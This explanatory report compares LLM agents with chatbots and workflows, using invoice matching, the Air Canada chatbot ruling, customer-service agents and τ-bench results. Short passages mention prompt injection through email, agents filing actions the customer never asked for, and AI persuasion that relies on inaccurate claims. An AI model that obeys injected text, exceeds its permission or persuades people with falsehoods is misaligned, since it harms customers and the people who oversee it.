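# General-purpose agents, specialised agents built into software, and how both differ from chatbots

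## What chatbots, workflows and agents are, and how an agent works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text in reply to its input. A chatbot uses an LLM only to produce replies, and the reader decides what to do with them. A workflow runs steps in an order that a programmer has fixed in code, and an LLM carries out some of those steps. In an agent, the LLM chooses its next action, receives the result and continues until it judges the task done. The term "agentic system" covers both workflows and agents.

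A general-purpose agent is meant to handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. ChatGPT's agent features are a well-known example. An integrated specialised agent does one kind of job inside existing software, such as entering bills in an accounting system, using tools and data that its developer chose for that job.

A company might order 100 brackets at $5 each and receive a bill for $8 each. A clerk could paste the order and the bill into a chatbot and ask what is wrong. The accounting software could compare the two by a fixed rule and hold the bill back. An agent inside that software could read the bill, find the supplier and prepare the accounting entry. A general-purpose agent could search the clerk's email for an agreed price rise, and then write to the supplier.

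One reason to distinguish agents from chatbots is that they can cause harm in different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty deployed products, points out that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly.

### One pass of the agent loop

Suppose an agent is given the bracket invoice and told to find out why it exceeds the order. One attempt at the task, from instruction to end, is called a run. During a run, the agent repeatedly goes through the same loop.

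1. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, assembles a text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the task.
2. The model takes in this text and produces output. The output can be a message to a person, or it can be a tool call: a request in a set format that names a tool and fills in its parameters, here perhaps an order search with the number printed on the invoice.
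3. The scaffold checks the request against the agent's permissions. If the developer has put an approval gate at this point, the scaffold waits for a person's consent. Then it runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result (100 brackets, $5 each) to the text and calls the model again.
5. With the order now in view, the model chooses again. It might look up the warehouse receipt, search the mail or ask the buyer.
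6. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer in place of another tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit such as a maximum number of passes.

The model only produces text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions, so the model never accesses the ledger directly. The scaffold also supplies the memory, since the model ordinarily has no record of earlier steps except what the scaffold passes back to it. An agent's action space is everything it is technically able to read, change or send. The scaffold's tools and permissions limit that space, however capable the model is.

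The results of an agent's actions matter because the model can be wrong about what its last action did. *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024 for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls these results "ground truth". The agent uses them to check its progress. The guide also shows how much the scaffold can matter. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had left the starting folder. They kept the same model but changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The engineers report spending more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

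A connector is a ready-made link between an agentic product and other software, such as a mailbox or an accounting system. It gives the model tools for reading or changing the data in that software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common standard for connectors. A software company can write one connector, and any agent that supports MCP can use it.

### Who decides the next step, and when

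Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the process. In a workflow, models and tools run "through predefined code paths", which a programmer sets before the run begins. In an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", deciding the next step during the run.

The guide's examples of workflows suggest that this is a matter of degree. At one end is prompt chaining, where one model call might write marketing copy and the next translate it, in a fixed order that the model's output can't change. The programmer has just as much control when several calls run in parallel, either on separate parts of a task or on the same question to take a vote. Routing gives the model a little more control. It classifies a customer's message as a refund request, technical problem or general question, and the code follows the branch that a programmer wrote for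 that label. In a loop where one call drafts and another criticises, the second call's assessment can determine the number of rounds. In what Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks the task into subtasks that the programmer didn't specify in advance, such as changes to particular files in a program, and assigns them to other model calls.

Anthropic classifies all of these as workflows, but the last one is hard to distinguish from an agent because the model decides most of what happens. It seems better to say that a workflow becomes more agentic as the model, rather than the code, makes more of the decisions during the run.

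The guide advises developers to leave as few of these decisions to the model as they can. For many applications, a single well-prepared model call is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be foreseen. Agents cost more and take longer, and an early error can compound through every later step. This advice comes from work with customers, not from a measured comparison. Still, Anthropic sells model use, and an agent uses more of it than a single call, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to recommend the simpler design.

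The bracket invoice contains both sorts of problem. Checking $8 against $5 takes the same steps every time. Finding out why the supplier charged $8 might take reading one email or making a dozen enquiries, so no programmer can write out the steps in advance.

### Four properties, and a word without an agreed meaning

To decide what counted as an agent in their survey, Staufer and colleagues took four properties from earlier work and set working thresholds for them. Autonomy means that the system can operate with little oversight, or at least share the planning and the work with its user. Goal complexity means that it can break a high-level objective into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. Environmental interaction means that it can change something and not merely converse, so a product needed write access to a computer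 and a choice of tools. Generality means that it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The last property, generality, differs from the others because an agent that only processes invoices can lack it and still run the full loop described above. The survey also separately excludes products confined to one domain, such as legal analysis. Requiring generality makes sense for a survey of products with broad reach, but it would be strange in a definition of "agent". Staufer and colleagues do not propose it as one, and they state that they do not decide among the existing definitions.

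The word "agent" has many definitions. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. The programmer Simon Willison, who has collected definitions for some time, complained in *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's guide of the same title, that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their meaning. By September 2025 he thought the problem was nearly over. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A few weeks later he complained again about press material in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined an agent as a system that does work independently on the user's behalf.

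The two wordings cover different systems. A fixed workflow that pays bills overnight does work independently on someone's behalf, but its model directs nothing. An agent that must ask before each action fits Willison's loop but is hardly independent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, found that there was still no standard definition a year after Willison's truce. Its own scheme has five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (roughly, whether the system stays consistent over time). Generality is not among them, and the list in the Index does not include learning.

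Willison was probably right about the engineers he talks to but too hopeful about everyone else. Users are confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what an agent could do and sometimes misjudged when they had to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

### Five levels of autonomy

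Autonomy has the most developed scale of the properties in these lists. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by what is left for the user to do. The paper illustrates each level with the same model, tools and request. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

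| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on request, completes lines of code | Plans and directs the whole of the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the plan, reassigns tasks, takes over at any moment |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
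| L4 | Approver | Does the work alone until it meets a login page or needs consent to a report format | Approves, refuses, or supplies what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own data analysis | Reads the activity log or uses the off-switch |

The level names describe the user's role. At L3, the agent consults the user, who may be unable to take over the work directly. Such scales are an old idea. *Sheridan and Verplank* drew up ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies to grade the risk of agents they build themselves, adopts the five levels above.

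Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can stop for consent before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator and does sums in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has a browser, a terminal and a mailbox but keeps asking for guidance has low autonomy and high agency. The second agent's action space is the larger concern for anyone worried about damage, even though its autonomy is lower.

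Feng and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could use to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, then a user helps a little more in each round until it passes a chosen success rate. Its level depends on how much help it needed. But this test would partly measure capability, which fits poorly with their main claim. A weak agent that its developer built to run unattended would fail the early rounds and be graded below the level at which it actually runs. Checking what the agent's controls let a user do may be more reliable.

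### Three questions that product names run together

The word "agent" on a product page may refer to how many kinds of task the system takes, whether it runs in a chat product or inside other software, or how much it does without a person. Existing products combine these properties in different ways, although people tend to assume that a general agent runs in a chat window and acts independently, while a specialised agent runs in business software and only follows instructions.

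| Product | Kinds of task | Where it lives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Many | Chat product | L1 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Many | Chat product | L2 to L4 |
| Deep research modes | One: researched reports | Chat product | L3 to L5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Many | Office and other software | L1 |
| Perplexity Comet | Many | Web browser | L4 to L5 |
| Basware Matching Agent | One: invoice mismatches | Invoice software | About L1 |
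| An agent built with HubSpot Breeze | Usually one | Sales and marketing software | L5 once it runs on automatic triggers |

The levels for ChatGPT, deep research, Comet and Breeze come from Staufer and colleagues, who graded products as they stood at the end of 2025. Feng and colleagues give Copilot as an example of L1. The level for the Matching Agent is inferred from the description by its vendor, Basware, which makes invoice-handling software. Basware says the feature explains why an invoice failed to match, picks out the relevant lines and recommends what the clerk might do next. Because its output is advice to a person, it is closer to a chatbot with a very narrow subject, despite its name. Deep research also gives the person only text, in the form of a report, but it works more like an agent because the model chooses one search after another to produce it.

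Autonomy can also vary when the same software does the same job. SAP describes an agent that handles faulty invoices "autonomously or by guiding users with resolution options". ChatGPT offers different levels of autonomy in a single window, so a user may not anticipate which requests will lead to an action on a website and which will only produce an answer.

### One invoice, four systems

In the brackets example, a clerk using a chatbot chooses every step. She copies the invoice and the order into the chat window, asks for a comparison and gets back a note of the $3 difference, perhaps with a draft letter to the supplier. If the warehouse receipt matters, she has to find it and paste it in. The chatbot doesn't change any records, so she has to take any further action herself.

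A fixed workflow needs no question from her. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* describes a common version, which accountants call three-way matching:

1. The software compares the unit price on the invoice with the price on the order.
2. It compares the quantity on the invoice with the quantity on the warehouse receipt.
3. It checks any price difference against a tolerance, which is zero unless the company sets another.
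4. If the difference is too large, it shows a warning icon on the invoice page.
5. It then either requires approval before anyone can post the invoice to the accounts or lets the clerk post it with a warning, depending on the company's settings.

Programmers chose these steps and the company's accountants chose the tolerance. With a 5 percent tolerance, the highest acceptable price is $5.25, so the brackets fail the check. The check changes only the invoice's match status. It uses no language model, though vendors have begun to add one. Sage Intacct, another accounting product, uses AI to flag the lines that do not match, and its example is an item ordered at $5 and billed at $8. A person then edits the lines or posts the exception. The fixed rule cannot discover that the buyer accepted the higher price in an email. For that reason AWS's *Agentic AI to manage ERP Exceptions*, guidance from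 Amazon's cloud business, recommends that companies keep the fixed match and send only the failures to an agent. This is a vendor's recommendation and the guidance reports no results, but it divides the work as Anthropic's distinction would suggest.

The Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software for smaller companies, is a specialised agent for this work. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, it monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, uses a text-recognition service to extract the details, identifies the supplier, suggests an account for each line and prepares a draft. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks a supervisor. Microsoft set these stages, but the model chooses how to carry out each one, and Microsoft stresses that the steps "aren't hardcoded". The model works through the program's pages much as a human user would,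 using captions and tooltips to decide what to click, and tries to correct its entry when an error message appears.

It is less clear whether the agent would catch the bracket problem by itself. In its overview, Microsoft says the agent does not support purchase order matching. But a Microsoft release plan scheduled a public preview of that feature for January 2026. *Automate the Gaps* (Kersten, 2026), a blog post from a firm that specialises in Microsoft's software, describes the agent as supporting three-way matching by June. The overview was most likely out of date. None of these documents explains what the agent does after finding a price that is too high.

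The limits on what it can change are much better documented. It produces drafts and never posts an invoice. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, a person must always approve creating a supplier or turning a draft into a purchase invoice. A supplier record that the agent creates stays blocked until somebody unblocks it. The agent has its own user identity in the system, so the records show which entries it made, and a side panel displays a timeline of each run with the reasons for its suggestions. A supervisor can stop it at any point. But users cannot see the agent's standing instructions, which are in its code, according to an earlier version of the FAQ. Microsoft intends to make some of the supervisor's reviews optional in time. That would raise the agent's level of autonomy without changing its model or its job, which is what Feng and colleagues mean when they call autonomy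 a design decision.

With a general-purpose agent in a chat product, the clerk describes the outcome she wants, such as "find out why this bill is higher than our order and sort it out with the supplier". No one has set the steps in advance. The model might search her mail through a connector, open the accounting system in a browser, compare the figures, find the message about the price rise, and draft either a correction to the order or a complaint. It might also start with the complaint. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a browser and a terminal, and asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout.

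What such an agent can change depends on what the clerk has connected and where she has logged in. It may be able to change less than the Payables Agent if she has connected only her mail, or far more if her own account lets her post invoices and approve payments. She follows the run in the chat window, but her colleagues in the accounts department don't, and if the agent signed in with her account, the accounting system will show the changes as hers. When the agent reads her mail, it may also wrongly treat text written by strangers as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection.

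The two kinds of agent can work on the same ledger. In April 2026, Microsoft's *What's new and planned for Dynamics 365 Business Central* listed an improved MCP server that lets outside agents connect to the accounting software. A general agent could then use the same data as the Payables Agent, and even the same model. Microsoft wrote the Payables Agent's instructions and picked its tools, and an administrator set its permissions before the invoice arrived. For the general agent, the clerk does much of this herself when she types her request.

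## Customer service from Air Canada's chatbot to agents that issue refunds

The clerk with the bracket invoice can check a chatbot's answer against the order before she acts on it, but a customer who asks a company's chatbot about its rules has much less to check the answer against. Customer service is therefore a clear example of how a chatbot can cause a loss without changing any record, and of what is different when the software can also carry out requests.

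### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the reply, customers who "have already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, which the reply linked to, excluded claims made after the journey.

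Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 the same day and a ticket home for $845.38 five days later. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had discussed claiming it retroactively. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

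Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

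Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

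Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary named after the case, calls the ruling an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have followed a script without using a language model.

The chatbot could not sell a ticket or refuse a refund. Its false statement cost money only because Moffatt believed it and bought two tickets, and the airline then applied its actual policy. If Moffatt had opened the link, or the employee on the telephone had mentioned the rule, there might have been no loss. When a chatbot's answer takes effect only through people's decisions, they have several chances to catch a mistake, but they need a reason to check.

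### Harm through people can still be serious

A chatbot can also persuade people to do things they had not planned to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems shifted political attitudes by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

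Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. Most of the effect on attitudes faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But a short-lived belief can still lead someone to act, as Moffatt did in buying the tickets. The participants were volunteers in paid online studies, so the effects may be smaller on people who have not agreed to a long conversation.

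### The same job with permission to act

An agent working for the airline could look up the booking, apply the fare rule and pay the refund. If it applied the wrong rule, it could pay a refund the airline did not owe or refuse one that it did, even if nobody had believed a false statement.

*Introducing OpenAI Presence* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a product for building such agents, which talk to customers or employees by voice or chat. A company starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems or handling insurance claims, and gives the agent only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. In a billing case, the agent works out what the caller wants, verifies their identity, looks up the account, applies the company's policy and takes an approved action. The company decides what the agent can do alone, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

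This makes Presence an integrated specialised agent, like Microsoft's Payables Agent. The five autonomy levels fit it a little awkwardly because two people share the user's role, with the customer making the request and a company employee approving it.

Before launch, the company can run the agent through simulated conversations that include ordinary and risky requests. OpenAI gives the example of simulating a new refund policy. Grading software checks whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and passed the case to a person when it should have. After launch, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, examines conversations that went badly and proposes changes to the agent. The company's staff test each change against the current version and approve it before release.

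OpenAI uses Presence on its own English-language telephone support line. It reports that Presence resolves 75 percent of incoming issues without human help, and that the improvement process cut transfers to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not define "resolves" or count wrong refunds. Moffatt's conversation with the Air Canada chatbot also ended without an employee stepping in, and a company that counted only transfers to staff could have recorded it as a success. OpenAI calls the product "proven", but it names only three outside companies, of which BBVA and IAG are "exploring" uses and SoftBank is "testing" one.

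### Which steps go into code

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, offers a comparable product called Agentforce. It gives companies more explicit control over the order of the agent's steps. Companies might want this control because, as *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) explains, a developer can instruct a model to verify a customer before sharing order details but cannot guarantee that the model will do so every time.

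In the earlier version of Agentforce, the model chose every step during the conversation. Salesforce now says that design was hard to test, because small differences in wording could change the steps an agent took for the same request. Agents sometimes lost information that a customer had already given or returned to a finished step. The version on general release since February 2026 adds Agent Script, a language in which developers write some instructions as code that runs without the model and others as prompts for the model.

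Salesforce's main example is a bank transfer:

1. The agent asks for the two accounts and the amount. Code checks that none is missing and that the amount is above zero.
2. Code compares the amount with a transfer limit. If it is too high, the model offers the customer some alternatives.
3. Code fetches the balance. If there is not enough money, code calculates the shortfall and the model explains it.
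4. Once every check has passed, code changes a stored value called "validation_passed" from false to true. Only then does the transfer tool appear in the list of tools that the model receives.
5. If the model calls the tool, code fills in the accounts and the amount from the values it has checked.

Hiding the tool is much stronger than telling the model not to use it, because the model cannot call a tool that the scaffold hasn't offered, however the customer phrases the request. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the stored value itself, since that would bring back the uncertainty that the check was meant to remove. An airline could do the same for bereavement fares by hiding the refund tool until code has confirmed that the customer applied before travelling.

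The pattern limits what the agent can do but not what it can say. A model could still tell a grieving customer that a refund is available after the flight, and the customer could book because of that. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product at Salesforce, describe a final check that each reply is based on accurate information and follows the company's instructions. But Salesforce lists this check among the steps that call a language model, so it gives a weaker guarantee than hiding the tool.

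Code also introduces its own mistakes. If the condition that reveals a tool stays true after the tool has run, the model may call the tool repeatedly. Salesforce advises developers to make the condition false after the first use. It also documents a setting that shows a tool's result to the customer immediately but, as a side effect, skips any code the developer placed after the model's turn, such as a compliance check.

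Kharrat and van Leuken grade agents on six levels of control. At level 1, the model chooses freely among actions. The next levels add written instructions, company data, stored values and calls to fixed programs, and level 6 adds Agent Script. The scale measures how tightly the company directs the model, so a level 6 agent may still handle a customer's whole request without an employee.

### The case for giving the model less freedom

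Campfire, a company that sells AI accounting software, made a general argument for this kind of design in Observer in October 2026. Five different drafts of a sales email may all be useful, but a company with the same Uber charge in its records 500 times generally wants it categorised the same way every time. Campfire therefore stopped asking its model to categorise transactions directly and now has it write a program that applies a set of rules to the data. The program gives the same result whenever it runs on the same input.

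People can also inspect and test such a program before running it on the accounts. Campfire admits that both the code and the rules may be wrong. A wrong rule would put all 500 charges in the wrong category, and a rule that files every Uber charge under travel would misfile a food delivery. But an accountant who finds an error can correct the rule and run the program again. If a model had judged each charge separately, the accountant would have to look for mistakes one by one.

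Salesforce makes a similar point about audits. A bank may have to show that it followed a specific process for a specific transaction, and "the agent decided" will not satisfy a compliance reviewer. Known rules also make testing easier. If no customer may receive a refund after travelling, a tester can write requests for such refunds and check that they all fail.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from mistakes that testing misses. A billing agent without access to insurance claims cannot alter a claim, whatever a caller says to it. This works only if the company sets the permissions correctly.

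Cost is another reason. Even a simple conversation in the older Agentforce took at least three model calls, one each to identify the type of request, choose an action and write the reply. Longer tasks took five or more. Campfire says it trained a small open-source model further for accounting work, and that this model is slightly more accurate than leading commercial models and costs about 2 percent as much to run. It does not claim that small models are better in general. Campfire also says it once went back to an older model because a newer one did worse on its customers' work.

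Campfire sells the kind of system it recommends and gives no data that would let outsiders check these results. Salesforce also criticises its old version while advertising a new one, but its account of the old faults is specific enough to be useful. TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI*, by the founder of New Gradient, another vendor, argues that specialised systems will give companies a lasting advantage because general models become available to every competitor. Its examples are image-analysis systems for quarries and peatland, which use data from one business. They are weak evidence about customer-service agents like Presence and Agentforce, which are specialised mostly through their instructions, tools and permissions. Agentforce uses models from OpenAI or Anthropic for its reasoning.

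### Requests that nobody wrote a rule for

Fixed rules work when a developer has anticipated the request. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, observes that a cheap, simple workflow is enough for many requests, but a meaningful share are harder. The customer may have several goals that affect each other, or may specify what to do if the preferred option is impossible. The agent may also need the customer's confirmation before it changes a record.

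In a test case from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange for each delivered order, so she has to choose. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should tell her both figures and return the bottle. A programmer could write a rule for this request, but not for every combination of wishes and conditions that customers might bring.

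Older customer-service bots could not handle such requests. Salesforce's *AI Agents vs. Chatbots* uses "chatbot" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a program that follows a script. Such a bot fails when a question falls outside its script, and older bots often passed customers with billing disputes to an employee. Abhi Rathna, a product manager at Salesforce, nevertheless expects companies to keep scripted bots for some customer conversations and use agents for others.

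Salesforce also concedes that too many rules make an agent rigid and expensive to maintain. It recommends leaving more to the model in open-ended support, low-stakes enquiries, and new businesses whose processes are still changing.

A rule can also work exactly as written and still defeat its purpose. In the bank example, when a transfer is over the limit, one of the options the agent offers is to split it into several smaller transfers. If the bank set the limit to prevent large losses, the code would enforce it while the agent explained how to get around it. An experienced bank employee might notice the problem, and a model might also detect it if the script left the model any room to refuse.

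The dispute is mostly about which decisions to put into code. Few people would rely on a model's judgement to check a customer's balance, or try to write a fixed rule for every way a customer might describe a problem. The harder cases are company policies that are too long or have too many exceptions to code easily. For these, how reliably a model can follow a written policy matters a good deal.

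### Tests with simulated customers

The τ-bench family of tests measures this. It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents and so has an interest in the subject. Yao and colleagues built the original version in 2024 around an online shop and an airline. A test works like this:

1. A language model plays the customer. It receives a hidden instruction that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for.
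2. The agent receives the company's written policy and a set of tools. In the shop, seven tools change records and eight do not.
3. The two exchange messages, and the agent calls tools when it chooses, until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the only correct end state. It also checks that the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed, such as the two amounts in the water bottle case.

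The agent passes only if both checks succeed, so it fails if the wrong refund is in the database, however polite the conversation was. But the test can miss some violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by making the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

The tools enforce some of the rules. If an agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, it gets an error. Other rules appear only in the policy text. For example, the agent has to use a passenger's membership and cabin class to work out how many free bags they may take. A product like Agentforce could put the baggage rule into code as well. The scores therefore measure how well models follow policies when they have a fair amount of freedom, and a well-scripted product might do better with the same model.

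In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telephone support, where the customer also has to take steps such as changing a phone setting. Agents succeeded significantly less often when they had to guide a customer through these steps than when they performed them alone.

Models have since become much better at these tests. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80 percent of the airline, shop and telephone tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on telephone support, but the models' developers supplied all thirty scores on that list, and nobody has verified them.

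In March 2026, Sierra released a harder test based on a bank. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The average task requires between nine and ten tool calls and information from about 19 of the documents. One task combines a disputed payment with a request for a higher credit limit. The policies for the two requests interact, so the agent has to handle them in the right order, and it must later refuse a claim that contradicts policy.

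The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the bank tasks on one attempt. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that success reached only about 40 percent even when the researchers gave the agent exactly the documents it needed. Searching was therefore only part of the problem, since agents often failed to apply the right rules even when they had them. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent. In independent runs of the test, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max highest at 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. These runs may differ from Sierra's in their settings, so small gaps between the two lists mean little.

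Sierra found that many models failed some tasks because they took the correct actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card. Narrow permissions would not necessarily prevent this, because a bank's agent may need to file disputes and order cards in its ordinary work. The bank could require the customer to confirm before the agent does either.

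Sierra also found that the strongest agents kept searching the documents during the conversation. If a customer suddenly mentioned a medical emergency, these agents looked for a procedure that covered it, while weaker agents continued with their original plan. This supports giving agents some freedom, since a fixed order of steps would need a branch for every surprise.

Telephone calls are harder for agents. In Sierra's March tests, text agents that reasoned before replying completed about 85 percent of tasks, while voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent with realistic background noise, accents and interruptions. In one common failure, the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address at the start of the call and could not verify the caller. OpenAI's figure of 75 percent for its telephone line is not comparable with these results. Real callers may ask easier questions than Sierra's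 simulated ones, the systems differ, and OpenAI measured whether the issue ended without human help, not whether the database was correct.

The tests contain errors. For Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, researchers kept only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. They removed tasks with wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or flights on dates that had already passed. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy would have failed. Sierra has since corrected many tasks in its own versions.

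### How often an agent succeeds every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent would handle the same request correctly again. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k, a common measure in programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming because a programmer can generate several solutions and keep one that works, which a customer-service agent can't do with refunds.

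Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent. The chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 43 percent. To estimate pass^k from a test, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If three out of four attempts succeed, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of those pairs contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 for that task is 3/6, or 50 percent.

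The figure of 43 percent assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. The result changes when they are not, even if the average stays at 90 percent:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Tasks that always succeed remain at 100 percent however often the agent repeats them. Repetition reduces only the scores of the uncertain tasks, and a task that always fails has nothing left to lose. For a given average, pass^k is therefore lowest when every task is equally hard. The published results are far above that minimum:

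| Test and model | One attempt | All k attempts | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-4o | 61% | about 25% (k = 8) | 2% |
| Bank, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| Bank, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2% |

So these models handle some tasks quite dependably and fail others nearly every time. But a consistent agent isn't necessarily an accurate one. On Princeton's list, an agent with 32.1 percent accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency of outcome, presumably because it keeps failing the same tasks, while one with 78.5 percent accuracy scores 0.50.

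A company mostly serves different customers with different requests, so pass^k is not the chance that its next eight customers all get the right result. If their requests are a random sample, that chance is 43 percent for any agent with an average success rate of 90 percent, however much the requests vary in difficulty. Pass^k is useful for showing how an agent's failures are spread across requests. If the agent always fails the same tenth of requests, the company can try to recognise them and send them to employees. If it fails one time in ten on every kind of request, there is no obvious group to send, and the company needs a way to check or reverse individual actions.

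It also affects how much a company should trust a test before launch. Based on GPT-5.5's results, if it succeeds once on a randomly chosen bank task, the chance that its next three attempts at the same task all succeed is about 55 percent (20.6 divided by 37.4). A company that simulates a new refund policy should run each conversation several times before letting the agent issue refunds.

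## How a general agent was built into ChatGPT

OpenAI designed Presence for companies that want an agent to do one job, but it built an agent into ChatGPT that was meant to take on almost anything a user might ask. It built this agent in four releases between July 2025 and September 2026, each of which extended what the agent could work with. At first the agent started a run only when the user asked, but by the last release it could look for work by itself.

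| Release | What it added | What could start a run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A virtual computer with a browser and a terminal | The user's request, or a scheduled repeat of it |
| Workspace agents, April 2026 | Agents that a team builds and shares | A request, a schedule or a colleague's message in Slack |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Long tasks across connected apps and the user's own files | A request, a schedule or an event, such as feedback arriving by email |
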